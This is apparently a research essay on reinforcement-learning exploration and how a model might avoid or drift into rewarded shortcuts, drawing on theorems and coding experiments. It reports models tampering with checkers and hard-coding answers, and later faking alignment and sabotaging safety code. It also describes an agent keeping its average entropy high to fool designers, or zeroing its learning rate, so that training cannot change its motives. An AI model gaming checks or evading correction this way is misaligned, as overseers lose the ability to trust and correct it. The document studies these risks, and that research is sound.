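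the average negative log-probability of what the model wrote. Averaged over all the answers the model might give, this is its entropy per token. But an entropy bonus is the same whichever token the model samples, while *B* rewards the particular answer for being unlikely.

Dai and colleagues warn that an exploration bonus may teach a model to write strange but poor answers, which they call reward hacking, or may keep it exploring without settling. They therefore cap the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the original reward, so that it can't turn a penalty into a gain, and reduce its weight during training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO. Average accuracy rose from 48.2% to 50.6% over four problem sets, and by about 2.5 points on two sets of hard competition problems. A second version adds several value estimators to PPO and rewards disagreement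 among them. With 16 estimators, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. Both gains are small, and the method was tested on only one model in one field.

They prove that, among correct answers, the bonus raises the probability of the more surprising ones by a larger proportion. This is useful exploration in mathematics with a reliable checker. In the coding example, however, "correct" means whatever the checker accepts. If an agent almost never tampers, successful tampering is both accepted and surprising, so it is among the answers whose probability the bonus raises by the largest proportion.

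The averaging limits this effect in long answers. A single token with a gap of 10 adds 0.5 to the bonus of a 20-token answer but only 0.01 to that of a 1,000-token answer, which is usually much smaller than the ordinary variation between answers. GRPO's rescaling can amplify the effect. Plain GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards, but if the algorithm adds the bonus before rescaling, small differences in surprise alone determine which answers in such a group are reinforced. A tampered answer could then be reinforced even though tampering earned no extra reward.

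Dai and colleagues interpret their results more favourably. With either bonus, test accuracy rose more slowly at first and then overtook the baseline, which they take as a sign that the bonuses keep a model from settling too early on misleading high-reward answers. That could help a model that has already begun to favour a shortcut, but not one that avoids it, because for that model the shortcut is the surprising answer.

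Dai and colleagues mention two other designs: a count-based bonus by Bai and colleagues for training on human preferences, and a method by Gao and colleagues that borrows from random network distillation. In Dai and colleagues' own tests, the schedule for the bonus's weight mattered as much as the bonus itself. A constant weight brought no gain over plain GRPO, at 48.2%. The best schedule kept the weight high early in training and then cut it abruptly. On this evidence, designers would lose little capability by removing the bonus late in training, but the bonus is most useful early, when it also does most to expose the model to what it avoids.

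## Theorems that require an agent to try everything

The estimates so far depend on settings. A wider logit gap, a lower temperature or a smaller bonus makes an avoidance last longer. Some theorems about reinforcement learning don't depend on these settings. They concern agents that never stop trying every available action, and such an agent eventually takes even the action it avoids most strongly.

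### Exploration as a condition for learning

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table of estimates. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) is a forecast of the total reward, with later reward discounted, if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each action, the algorithm updates the entry:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) · *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α · [*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *b*)].

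Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions *b* available there, γ is the discount factor and α is now the step size. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, explain that this method doesn't strongly restrict how the agent chooses its actions, except that it must experience every action in every situation infinitely often. The agent could even choose entirely at random.

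The exception follows from a condition on the step sizes, which *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) sets out. For each entry, the steps must add up to infinity, so that they can overcome any wrong starting estimate, and their squares must add up to a finite total, so that noise averages out. No step is larger than 1, so if the agent tries an action only finitely often, its steps have a finite sum and don't meet the condition.

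SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next. It therefore learns the best policy only if the agent's chance of acting at random also shrinks to zero. Singh and colleagues call the combined requirement "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. An agent can satisfy it by acting at random with probability *c*/*n* on its *n*-th visit to a situation, with *c* between 0 and 1. An older alternative, starting episodes from every possible situation and action, is infeasible in practice according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

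With *c* = 0.9, an agent at the fork that prefers the intended path takes the shortcut on its *n*-th visit with probability 0.45/*n*. On average, this gives 1.3 exposures in the first ten visits, 4.4 in the first 10,000, and seven only after about 3.2 million. An agent that acted at random on a constant 1% of visits would average seven exposures after 1,400 visits. Both agents explore infinitely often, so Q-learning's guarantee covers both, but in a training run of a million visits only the second would average at least seven exposures.

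Singh and colleagues also describe how exploration itself can lead an agent to avoid some states. In their three-state example, one action is best for an agent that never explores, but it leads to a state where a random action can lose reward. The other action is therefore best for an agent that acts at random half the time. An on-policy learner accounts for its own random actions and learns to avoid such states. This doesn't help the coding agent avoid the shortcut, because taking the shortcut at random gains reward.

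These theorems assume that the agent explores, and the designer has to make sure it does. If the agent stops trying an action, the assumption fails and the theorem implies nothing about what the agent will learn.

### Guarantees that make exploration unavoidable

Later work instead starts from a guarantee of good performance and derives how much the agent must explore. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of the guarantee. Let *V* be the expected discounted reward of the agent's policy from the present moment on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let *V*\* be the same quantity for the best possible policy from that moment. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, *V*\* − *V* goes to 0 with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference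 over time goes to 0, which allows occasional lapses. Both definitions measure performance from the agent's current situation, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal covers only deterministic policies, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. A random policy can explore with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, which goes to 0 although the agent still explores infinitely often. Their agent, Inq, assigns a probability to each computable environment and considers "expeditions" of every length. The more it expects an expedition to change its beliefs, the more likely it is to take a step of that expedition. Its starting beliefs have finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn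 and its exploration fades. BayesExp, an earlier agent that is weakly optimal, explores in bursts whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a shrinking threshold.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) worked out the downside of this guarantee in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps encountering some recognisable kind of situation in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε above 0. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some time no recognisable opportunity offers even a small fixed chance of it. The theorem also needs the No Heaven assumption, which rules out near-maximal reward forever in the true environment.

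Theorem 1 states that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and there is no heaven, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

The proof begins with a lemma that the agent must try everything. Suppose the agent carried out some plan only twice, although the opportunity kept returning. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the agent carries out the plan a third time, and from then on pay the maximum reward forever. Both environments produce the same history, so the agent behaves the same in both. In the second one, it keeps passing up a value of 1 while its own value stays below 1, by the No Heaven assumption. It is therefore not optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any finite number of tries, so the agent carries out the plan infinitely often. If each try brings about the event with probability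 at least ε, the chance that it never happens after *n* separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^*n*, which goes to 0. With ε = 0.01, the chance is below 1% after 500 tries.

Cohen and colleagues prove the same result for weakly optimal agents, provided that opportunities for the event make up a lasting share of the agent's time. If those opportunities grow ever rarer, such an agent could avoid the event.

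### What the theorem implies about avoidance

The event can be any set of complete histories of actions, observations and rewards. Cohen and colleagues were mainly interested in the agent's destruction, but the event could also be that the agent tampers with the checker and collects the reward fifty times, which is enough to close the running example's logit gap of 10. The theorem implies that a strongly optimal agent eventually has this experience unless the opportunity disappears.

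The opportunity can disappear for harmless reasons, for example if the designers repair the checker. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer reach its own destruction, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability to end up in that state. Being cut off from one faulty checker is a much smaller loss, so the second branch of the theorem is more attractive for value drift than for destruction.

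If tampering at the fork gave the maximum reward at every step from then on, the true environment would contain a heaven, so the No Heaven assumption would fail and the theorem would not apply. This would not protect the agent, because a strongly optimal agent that can reach such a reward must approach the maximum value. The exception helps only if honest work gives the maximum reward forever and the agent can recognise this. Cohen and colleagues observe that such an agent could stop exploring, which would amount to freezing its policy.

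### The premises in real training

The theorem sets no limit on how long the event can take to happen, and real training ends. Inq, for example, takes each step of a five-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/150, and it decides afresh at every step. Unless it would take some of those steps anyway, it completes the expedition at most once in about 76 billion attempts. Inq still satisfies the theorem, but it would not complete a five-step tampering sequence like this in any real training run.

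Trained networks also have no guarantee of optimality in every computable environment. A commenter on Cohen's forum post about the paper, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, objected that these environments include worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and that someone who knows they won't change can do well without exploring exhaustively. Cohen replied that we are only fairly sure they won't, and that realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. He defended the trade-off but conceded that an agent with good prior knowledge need not try everything. Language models begin reinforcement learning with a lot of prior knowledge.

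In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked why the paper did not instead recommend Bayes-optimality, which means maximising expected reward under the agent's own beliefs. A Bayes-optimal agent may rationally stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues show this with an agent whose discount factor is 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 afterwards, and the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to that moment never coming. Trying the second action immediately has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, its probability that the action will never give 1 rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent may then avoid the action forever, even if the action has begun to give 1.

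The agent permanently avoids an open option, but it does so because of a belief about reward. A Bayes-optimal agent that came to believe the shortcut gave a reward of 2 would take it. Cohen also notes that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some set of starting beliefs, so knowing only that an agent is Bayes-optimal tells us little about which actions it will avoid.

Training usually proceeds in episodes that start afresh, whereas nothing resets in the theorem's world. Resets remove much of the danger that gave the paper its title, because a simulated robot that destroys itself loses only one episode. They do not undo value drift, because the network's parameters carry over from each episode to the next. Resets also help to meet the theorem's condition on access, because they return the agent to the same fork thousands of times. Singh and colleagues assume that every state can be reached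 from every other, and resets can make this true of the simulated world, but they do not reverse changes in the agent's values.

The classical proofs also require a separate table entry for each action in each situation, and Singh and colleagues leave function approximation, such as with a neural network, to later work. Without a table, the guarantee fails. A network may try the shortcut repeatedly and still not settle on it, or it may stop avoiding the shortcut without ever trying it, because similar behaviour was rewarded elsewhere. A chatbot also never returns to exactly the same conversation, so it cannot visit each situation infinitely often. The 2020 theorem avoids this difficulty by using kinds of situation that recur, such as "the test file is open".

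### How much of Turner's reply survives

Turner argued, in his example of the distant drug, that real agents can't safely try everything and that convergence theorems therefore don't apply to them "even in spirit". In the comments he added that the limit is unclear until someone specifies which situations the endless data come from and whether the agent may stop or modify its own training. He also noted that even theorems about finite time fail if the network can set its own learning rate to zero.

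Cohen and colleagues support the first part of Turner's reply by proving that guaranteed optimality leads to an agent's destruction or incapacitation. They call it reasonable for AIXI, an idealised Bayes-optimal agent, to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Practical results also support Turner. Singh and colleagues list programs that did very well while always choosing the action they rated highest, including the best backgammon player of the time. That method has no general guarantee of finding the best policy.

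But "even in spirit" is too strong for the training methods in use. Turner's argument is about an agent, or a designer, that decides what to try. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so sampling from it tries actions that nobody chose to try. For a single decision with separate logits, *Small steps no more* proves that this sampling is enough for the policy to settle eventually on the action with the highest reward, even without a guarantee across all computable worlds. In a sandbox with resets, designers have no reason to fear trying everything, so they deliberately add exploration.

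The disagreement then depends on how many times the agent visits the fork and how often it takes the shortcut there. Over 10,000 visits, the theorems are a fair guide to what will happen at a gap of 5, but at a gap of 15 Turner is right for most practical purposes. An agent could also keep its values by setting its own learning rate to zero, which would prevent reinforcement but leave the shortcut available.

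### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen's forum post drew a blunt conclusion from the theorem: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would rather have a person or some other trusted party explore on the agent's behalf. Cohen and colleagues built this idea into an agent called Mentee. Most of the time, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs about the environment. When it explores, it lets a mentor choose the action. It does so with probability

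β = Σ 1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)) · min{1, (η/*m*) · *V*ᴵᴳ(*m*, *k*)},

summed over every length *m* and every *k* from 0 to *m* − 1. The term *V*ᴵᴳ(*m*, *k*) is the information that Mentee expected, *k* steps ago, to gain from *m* steps under the mentor, measured as the KL divergence between its later and its earlier beliefs. Those beliefs cover both the environment and the mentor's own policy. The constant η sets how readily it asks. The weights add up to 1, so β never exceeds 1.

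Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, β goes to 0 and Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. If β exceeded some fixed level infinitely often, Mentee would gain infinite information, which is impossible because its initial beliefs have finite entropy. Once Mentee has nothing more to learn from following the mentor, it can predict how much reward doing so would earn, and it would switch to following the mentor if its own plan were worse. The proofs assume that Mentee considers the true environment and the mentor's true policy among its possibilities, and that it does not become ever more farsighted.

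Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers at least five moves from the start. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor, Inq, BayesExp and a Thompson sampling agent. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent explored until they fell into traps.

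The result shows that a weak mentor can be enough, since the mentor needed only to know what to avoid. But the dangerous cells in this grid also gave low rewards. The coding agent's dangerous option gives a higher reward than its safe one, and the experiment did not test such a case. A mentor who never tampers would keep Mentee from discovering the shortcut while exploring. But if Mentee worked out from other experience that tampering gives a reward of 2, it would tamper while exploiting. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalisation could lead Mentee to destruction in the same way, and they claim safety only for its exploration.

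They compare Mentee with an agent by Kosoy that takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. That rule would block the shortcut even if the agent knew the shortcut's reward. Kosoy proves that, in environments with finitely many states, the agent's total shortfall in reward stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. At the fork, the best action by the reward function is tampering, so a mentor who never tampers doesn't meet this condition. The agent would keep avoiding tampering and lose 1 in reward on every visit.

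## Exploration that the agent's own values direct

Mentee leaves exploration to a person. A more capable agent might choose its own experiments by judging which untried actions look worthwhile. Unlike random noise, that judgment depends on what the agent wants, so its values would also influence which experiences it has. If advanced agents explore this way, value-guided avoidance could last much longer than the figures for noise and temperature suggest.

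### The honest agent and the trick

A commenter under *Reward is not the optimization target* wrote a story about how this could plausibly happen, which Turner edited lightly and approved. The commenter did not intend it as a plan for making AI safe. In the story, an agent receives a reward of 1 when a person approves of its work and 0 otherwise. By the middle of training, honest and considerate behaviour has earned it approval, so reinforcement has given it a motive to be honest and no comparably strong motive to win approval at any cost. The agent then becomes able to see that if it tricked the person, training would reinforce the trick. It decides to stay well away from deception so that training never teaches it to want approval that way.

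In the story, the agent's distance from the trick protects it from random noise. Under the epsilon-greedy settings used earlier, each extra step the trick requires makes the agent a hundred times less likely to perform it by accident. An agent can therefore protect itself by staying more steps away from the trick, for instance by never drafting a misleading message, even one it doesn't mean to send.

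When exploration is smarter, the story relies on the agent's value function, its learned forecast of future reward. The commenter's example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent keeps a range of plausible values for each action, draws one value at random from each range and takes the action with the highest draw. If the agent puts a very low value on deceiving people, it should rarely draw a high value for it.

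This depends on how certain the agent is. Suppose it knows that honest work is worth 1 and estimates the trick at 0, with a normally distributed uncertainty around that estimate:

| Standard deviation of the estimate | The agent tries the trick once in |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 visits |
| 0.5 | 44 visits |
| 0.25 | 32,000 visits |
| 0.2 | 3.5 million visits |

A standard deviation of 0.25 protects the agent about as well as a logit gap of 10. But an agent that has never deceived anyone has no direct evidence of how much reward deception would bring, so its uncertainty should be large unless it generalises confidently from other situations. One commenter called the story's claim about smarter exploration plausible but overconfident.

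The story also treats two meanings of "value" as one. A value function forecasts reward, while the agent's values are the motives that steer it. The agent already knows that tricking the person would bring approval, so an accurate forecast would rate the trick at least as highly as honest work. The forecast stays low only if the value function does not reflect what the agent can work out by reasoning. This can happen because a value function usually learns from rewards the agent has received, and this agent has received none for deception. But as the forecasts improve, exploration guided by them would lead towards the trick, and only exploration guided by the agent's motives would lead away from it.

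### Which plans come to mind

Quintin Pope is a leading researcher in shard theory, which studies what AI training has in common with how people learn over a lifetime. He told Filan (2023) that a person's values influence both which plans come to mind and how the person ranks those plans. Someone working out how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters rescuing her. They don't think of an explosion that throws out her body, although that would also get her out.

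A language model that drafts several plans and then picks one goes through similar stages. Suppose it writes eight drafts, and each has a 1% chance of proposing tampering. At least one draft then proposes tampering in 7.7% of cases. If the model, using its own judgment, rejects the tampering in 99% of those cases, it tampers less than 0.1% of the time. If a higher temperature raises each draft's chance of proposing tampering to 10%, at least one does so in 57% of cases, but with the same rejection rate the model tampers only about 0.6% of the time. If a separate program ranks the drafts by predicted score instead, a tampering draft wins whenever one appears, so the model tampers 7.7% of the time at the lower temperature and 57% at the higher one.

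This matters more if Turner's later expectations are right. In a review of his own essay, he wrote that he had become less attached to the idea of shaping which motives form, because he no longer expected networks with goals of their own. He expected the most important systems to be language models combined with tools and supporting software. The people who write that software may decide which plans the system tries.

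Filan objected that what comes to mind also depends on what a person has done before and finds easy, which has little to do with values. Pope answered that people distinguish values from these other influences partly by which preferences others approve of and partly by which they want to keep. Someone who wants to remain a good person may not care about staying better at Python than at JavaScript, and would happily take a pill that improved their JavaScript beyond their Python.

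An agent that explores by judgment has to make the same distinction, recognising in advance which changes would alter its motives and which would only add a skill. It can't refuse every change, because reinforcement always changes it in some way and it would learn nothing. Pope doubts that deep learning systems have much insight into their own workings. He thought GPT-4 was much worse at introspection than a person, and he pointed out that introspection examines current thinking, whereas training changes the weights. A model could still know in general how rewards change behaviour, because its pretraining text includes plenty of discussion of how rewarding a cheat makes cheating more likely.

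### Trying new things as a habit

According to one reply to the story, the agent probably wouldn't stay so careful, because training in a complicated environment should reinforce the habit "try new things in case they're good". Suppose a new method has a 5% chance of raising the reward of every later attempt by 1, and otherwise lowers reward by 0.5 once. Trying it raises the expected total reward if at least ten attempts remain afterward.

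Training reinforces experimentation only if the later gains count towards the same return. An agent that answers one mathematics question per episode has little time to use a discovery. An agent that works on a large codebase for hours can find a useful tool early and use it for the rest of the episode, so training on long tasks should reinforce experimentation more strongly.

According to the reply, the habit would probably lead towards disguised manipulation of people, and more generally towards whatever earns the most reward in the situations the agent can reach and handle. The reply compared the agent to someone who reads so much about social tricks that they become slightly dishonest, even though they like people. Turner didn't know whether reading about social tricks makes people dishonest or dishonest people read more about them, and he didn't see how the comparison was relevant to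 the mechanism.

He thought that agents might at first acquire the habit in a general form, but that experience would narrow it to new things that, among other criteria, "aren't obviously going to cause bad value drift". He suggested that people probably find it negatively reinforcing to notice that their values have changed for the worse, and that after enough such episodes they become choosier about what to try. This could explain why he was curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime. He was not very confident that the account would apply to AI.

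The negative reinforcement is the part that may not carry over. Many algorithms reinforce an action in proportion to the temporal-difference error,

*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *r* is the reward, γ the discount factor, and *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) the forecasts before and after the action. Suppose the coding agent expects 1, tampers, collects 2 and ends the task. The error is +1, so training strengthens whatever led to the tampering, including the willingness to experiment. If the task continued, the forecast afterwards would have to fall below about −1 to make the error negative. A forecast trained on reward has no reason to fall just because the agent's values have changed.

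A commenter asked whether an agent's older motives, once weakened, could regain strength, so that the agent reacted with something like "what have I done?" and turned back, or whether this happens only in people. An ordinary agent could still learn the narrower habit of avoiding drift that later reduces its reward. For example, it might learn to cheat on one task and then fail others where the checker caught it. If its cheating always succeeded, it would never learn to avoid the drift.

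Training could also reinforce a more cautious habit, proposed in another comment, of trying new things if they are similar enough to things already known to be good. The commenter found it hard to say how this would compare with the bolder version. The cautious habit prevents large jumps, but small steps can still take the agent far from where it started if each accepted step becomes the standard for the next. A coding agent might skip a slow test, then an unreliable one, and eventually one that fails because its code is wrong. The moving reference policies described earlier have the same weakness.

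### Agents that learn from imagined actions

Some of the comments argued that more inventive agents would reach more situations. Exploring through random noise works badly when rewards are rare and every step opens many possibilities, so on this view advanced agents will need play, experiment design and reasoning backwards from a goal. Agents that also learn a model of the world could go straight to distant possibilities, including seizing control of their own reward.

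By the same line of argument, people are a weak counterexample, because they keep inventing new ways to stimulate themselves despite the strong incentives societies have built against it. People also usually damage their abilities in the process, because the human brain is hard to tamper with safely, but an AI might suffer no such damage. Another commenter responded to Turner's example of the distant drug by pointing out that some people do travel abroad for easier access to drugs. Turner argues that reward-seeking agents are not the default outcome, not that they are impossible.

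Learning with a model also weakens the premise that training reinforces only what the agent does. Dreamer, a family of model-based methods, trains its policy on sequences that its world model generates. An agent that never tampers in the real environment may still tamper in one of these sequences. If the model predicts a high reward there, the update strengthens tampering as though the agent had done it. With a logit gap of 10 and 100 simulated visits for every real one, the first simulated exposure comes after about 220 real visits instead of 22,000. The model has no data on the reward for tampering, and the agent may still be safe if the model predicts a low one.

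The forum post *reward is the optimization target of capabilities* accepts a narrow version of Turner's claim, that a policy trained by current methods doesn't necessarily act to maximise its reward function. But it argues that the people who design these methods do try to maximise reward, and gives the example of Dreamer, whose designers worked hard to make it effective. If designers notice that an agent is missing reward, they have a strong reason to improve its exploration until it collects that reward, whatever the agent would have chosen.

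### What one visit teaches

Exploration may take an agent somewhere it would not normally go. But Peli Grietzer, who gave the earlier example about ketamine and mathematics, concluded from it that an agent can explore fairly freely without being very vulnerable to value drift or needing complicated reasoning about its own training.

A rough calculation shows how the two effects of a visit, reinforcement and new knowledge, might compare. Suppose the logit gap is 10 times the agent's belief, between 0 and 1, that an action harms something it cares about. Before the first try the belief is 0.1, so the gap is 1 and the agent takes the action on 27% of visits. One bad experience raises the belief to 0.9 and the gap to 9. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward difference of 1, the reward reduces the gap by at most 0.2. The agent now takes the action about once in 6,600 visits. With exact gradients,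 the gap would take about 33,000 visits to close, compared with about 22 visits from a gap of 1 if the agent had learned nothing about the harm.

This depends on the agent seeing the harm. In Grietzer's example, the studying goes badly the same evening. When the coding agent tampers, it sees only that the check has passed, and the faulty program may cause trouble for users weeks later, outside its training. The agent may also have understood from the start that tampering defeats the purpose of the task. Its belief in the harm is then already close to 1, so a visit teaches it nothing and can only weaken its avoidance. Grietzer's argument therefore works better for dangers the agent doesn't know about than for temptations it already understands.

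Repeated exposures also change the result, because the agent learns about the harm only once but each reward reduces the gap. At 0.2 per exposure, a gap of 8.8 closes after 44 exposures. An agent that chose its own experiments would probably stop after the first one, but if a random rule forced the action on 5% of visits, the agent would have 44 exposures within about 900 visits.

A reply to Grietzer suggested that forecasts can generally "outpace" reinforcement, because a new forecast changes the context in which a reinforced habit operates. This requires an agent that keeps learning about the world while it is being reinforced. Pope describes cognition in people and language models as mostly the product of learning to predict, with a little reinforcement learning on top to direct it. People do both throughout their lives, but language models usually learn to predict first and go through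 reinforcement learning afterward, when the updates typically use only text the model generated.

A model could therefore read in a log that its tampering broke the program and avoid tampering for the rest of that episode, but the update would not directly carry this lesson into the next one. To avoid tampering, it would have to rely mainly on what it learned about the harm in pretraining. Pope mentioned research that mixes human preferences into pretraining, and he thought this brought language models closer to the way people learn.

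### Green and red potions

Grietzer's proposed jumping game would test which effect is faster in an actual network. Before the green potions appear, the agent would meet other items that raise or lower its jumping ability, so that it learns what such items do. A variation adds red potions, which strengthen the jump but reduce the total reward. The numbers below are only an illustration:

| Potion | Height of jump | Reward per metre | Total reward | Agent that cares about jumping | Agent that cares about reward |
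| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 m | 1 | 1 | | |
| Green | 0.8 m | 1.5 | 1.2 | avoids it | drinks it |
| Red | 1.2 m | 0.7 | 0.84 | drinks it | avoids it |

Grietzer expected that repeated reinforcement would eventually stop the agent drinking the red potions. He also wondered whether the red potions would lead the agent to form some internal representation of reward to make sense of what was happening. If so, an agent that met red potions first might respond to green ones more like a reward maximiser, and training that corrected one mistake would have made it more vulnerable to another.

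When a reader asked about the experiment, Grietzer had not run it, but he hoped to try something like it that year. He wanted to know whether an ordinary learner would protect itself. The gridworld tests by Opryshko and colleagues don't answer this, because their algorithm checks each experience before learning from it. An informative version of the experiment would make separate agents drink 1, 10 or 50 green potions and then let them choose. If agents avoided the potion after one drink but not after 50, knowledge would protect them only after few exposures.

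### Chosen and imposed exploration

An agent can avoid an experience out of habit, because it estimates the experience's value as low, or as part of a plan. Each kind of avoidance responds differently when the agent chooses its own experiments and when designers add an exploration bonus.

A habit of avoiding the shortcut can fail quickly once the agent explores by deliberating. A low logit contains no reason against the shortcut, so an agent that considers its options afresh may see the shortcut only as something it has never tried. If it also wants to try new things, it may pick the shortcut for that reason. The imposed bonuses described earlier would usually take much longer to overcome the same habit.

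An agent that is confident in its low value estimate for the shortcut is unlikely to try it and revise the estimate, as the figures for Thompson sampling show. An agent that is very uncertain about the estimate is more likely to try the shortcut. If designers add a large enough novelty bonus to the estimate, even a confident agent will take the shortcut.

A plan is the most likely of the three to survive exploration that the agent chooses, since the agent would pick experiments with the same judgment it uses to reject the trick. A plan protects the agent only as far as the agent can foresee the consequences. It can also survive an imposed novelty bonus for a time. The agent may know that visiting the shortcut would earn extra reward, but this gives it no motive to go unless it already wants reward. The protection disappears if designers put the bonus into the score that the agent uses to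 rank its plans. The agent will then use its foresight to look for an efficient route to whatever it has avoided. An entropy bonus works against both plans and habits.

A planning agent might also satisfy an entropy bonus without putting its values at risk. The bonus that Jin and colleagues used applies only when average entropy falls below a target. An agent that understood this could vary its wording and unimportant choices enough to keep the average above the target, while almost always making the same choice at the fork. Designers who watched only the average would think the agent was exploring as they intended. An agent could use the same method to protect a motive that its designers wanted to train away.

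## What training experiments show

The estimates so far of how long an avoidance lasts come mostly from formulas. Experiments on language models can test whether a behaviour that a model almost never produces becomes more common once training rewards it. Most of these experiments study cheating on coding tasks, because a program can count the cheats. But a model may rarely cheat at the start either because it avoids the cheat or because it doesn't come up with it, and few experiments tell these causes apart.

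### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns an arithmetic puzzle into a small coding task. The model must combine a few numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the program that checks the answer, and it returns edited versions of both. Training rewards the model for passing the check and for correct formatting. A separate exact test, not used in training, determines whether the model solved the puzzle. An answer that passes the check but fails the exact test counts as a hack.

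Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by GRPO on 4,000 puzzles. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack by reinforcement learning alone, while the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then used supervised learning to train the resistant models to imitate 15,599 answers by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the check, about 1.2% of which were cheats. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B still hacked at a rate near zero after this step, but their rates peaked at 80 to 90% under the reinforcement learning that followed.

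Khalifa and colleagues compared two of the trained models under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and under sampling at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Training | Hacks, greedy | Hacks, temperature 1 | Usual hack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning alone | 60.7% | 60.0% | Changes the target number |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Supervised start, then reinforcement learning | 96.3% | 85.0% | Rewrites the checker |

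The 7-billion-parameter model's hacking depended on the cheating examples in its initial supervised training. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. A model that imitated the unfiltered examples perfectly would cheat 1.2% of the time, which corresponds to a logit gap of 4.4. With 32 puzzles per batch and eight answers to each, it would produce about three cheating answers per training step. At a gap of 10, it would produce one about every 86 steps. A few cheating examples in the supervised data can therefore remove most of the protection a large gap gives, while the hacking rate still looks close to zero.

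Not every model followed this pattern. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even after the same supervised start. In another test, three small models each learned from 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20% were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time at all three percentages. Qwen2.5-3B hacked only about 19% of the time with 5% cheats, well below the 60% it had reached by reinforcement learning alone. The honest examples may have widened its logit gap, though the two set-ups differ in other ways.

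The temperatures in the table apply only after training, so they show how firmly the model has learned a habit, not how temperature affects learning. Sampling made the 7-billion-parameter model hack less often because it sometimes gave answers other than its most likely one, and some of those may have been broken files rather than honest solutions. The smaller model hacked at nearly equal rates with greedy decoding and with sampling. If it had chosen the hack with 60% probability on every puzzle, greedy decoding would probably have raised the rate towards 100%. More likely, it almost always hacks on some puzzles and almost never on others. In one transcript that fits this reading, the model tries three expressions, misses the target of 57 each time, supposes that the puzzle may contain an error, and changes the target to 175 to match its last attempt. It had no plan to cheat and was exposed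 to the hack after an ordinary failure to solve the puzzle.

Of the three carriers of avoidance (a habit, a value estimate and a plan), *Countdown-Code* can test only the habit. It also shows that reinforcing one way of cheating can make others more likely. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, a monitoring model checked the solutions that passed the visible tests for cheating. The share it judged to be cheats rose from 3% before any training to 38% after both stages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On these problems the models wrote the expected outputs into their code instead of rewriting the checker. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models generalise a disposition to exploit the reward. This is evidence of a broad habit, but we can infer little about a model's other motives from cheating on two kinds of coding task.

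### When cheating changes other behaviour

The stronger evidence about values comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models in the company's own coding environments, where three hacks were possible. A model could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or alter the test report. It learned about these hacks either from a prompt that described them or from synthetic documents (invented articles, blog posts and papers) that the researchers added to its training text before reinforcement learning.

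After reinforcement taught the models to hack, their behaviour also changed on tests unrelated to hacking. They pretended to accept their trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged code for safety research. This change fits the definition of value drift better than any hacking rate does, because it affects decisions that training never rewarded. The result supports the premise that exposure is harmful. It is less informative about whether avoidance would have prevented the exposure, because the researchers themselves told the models about the hacks.

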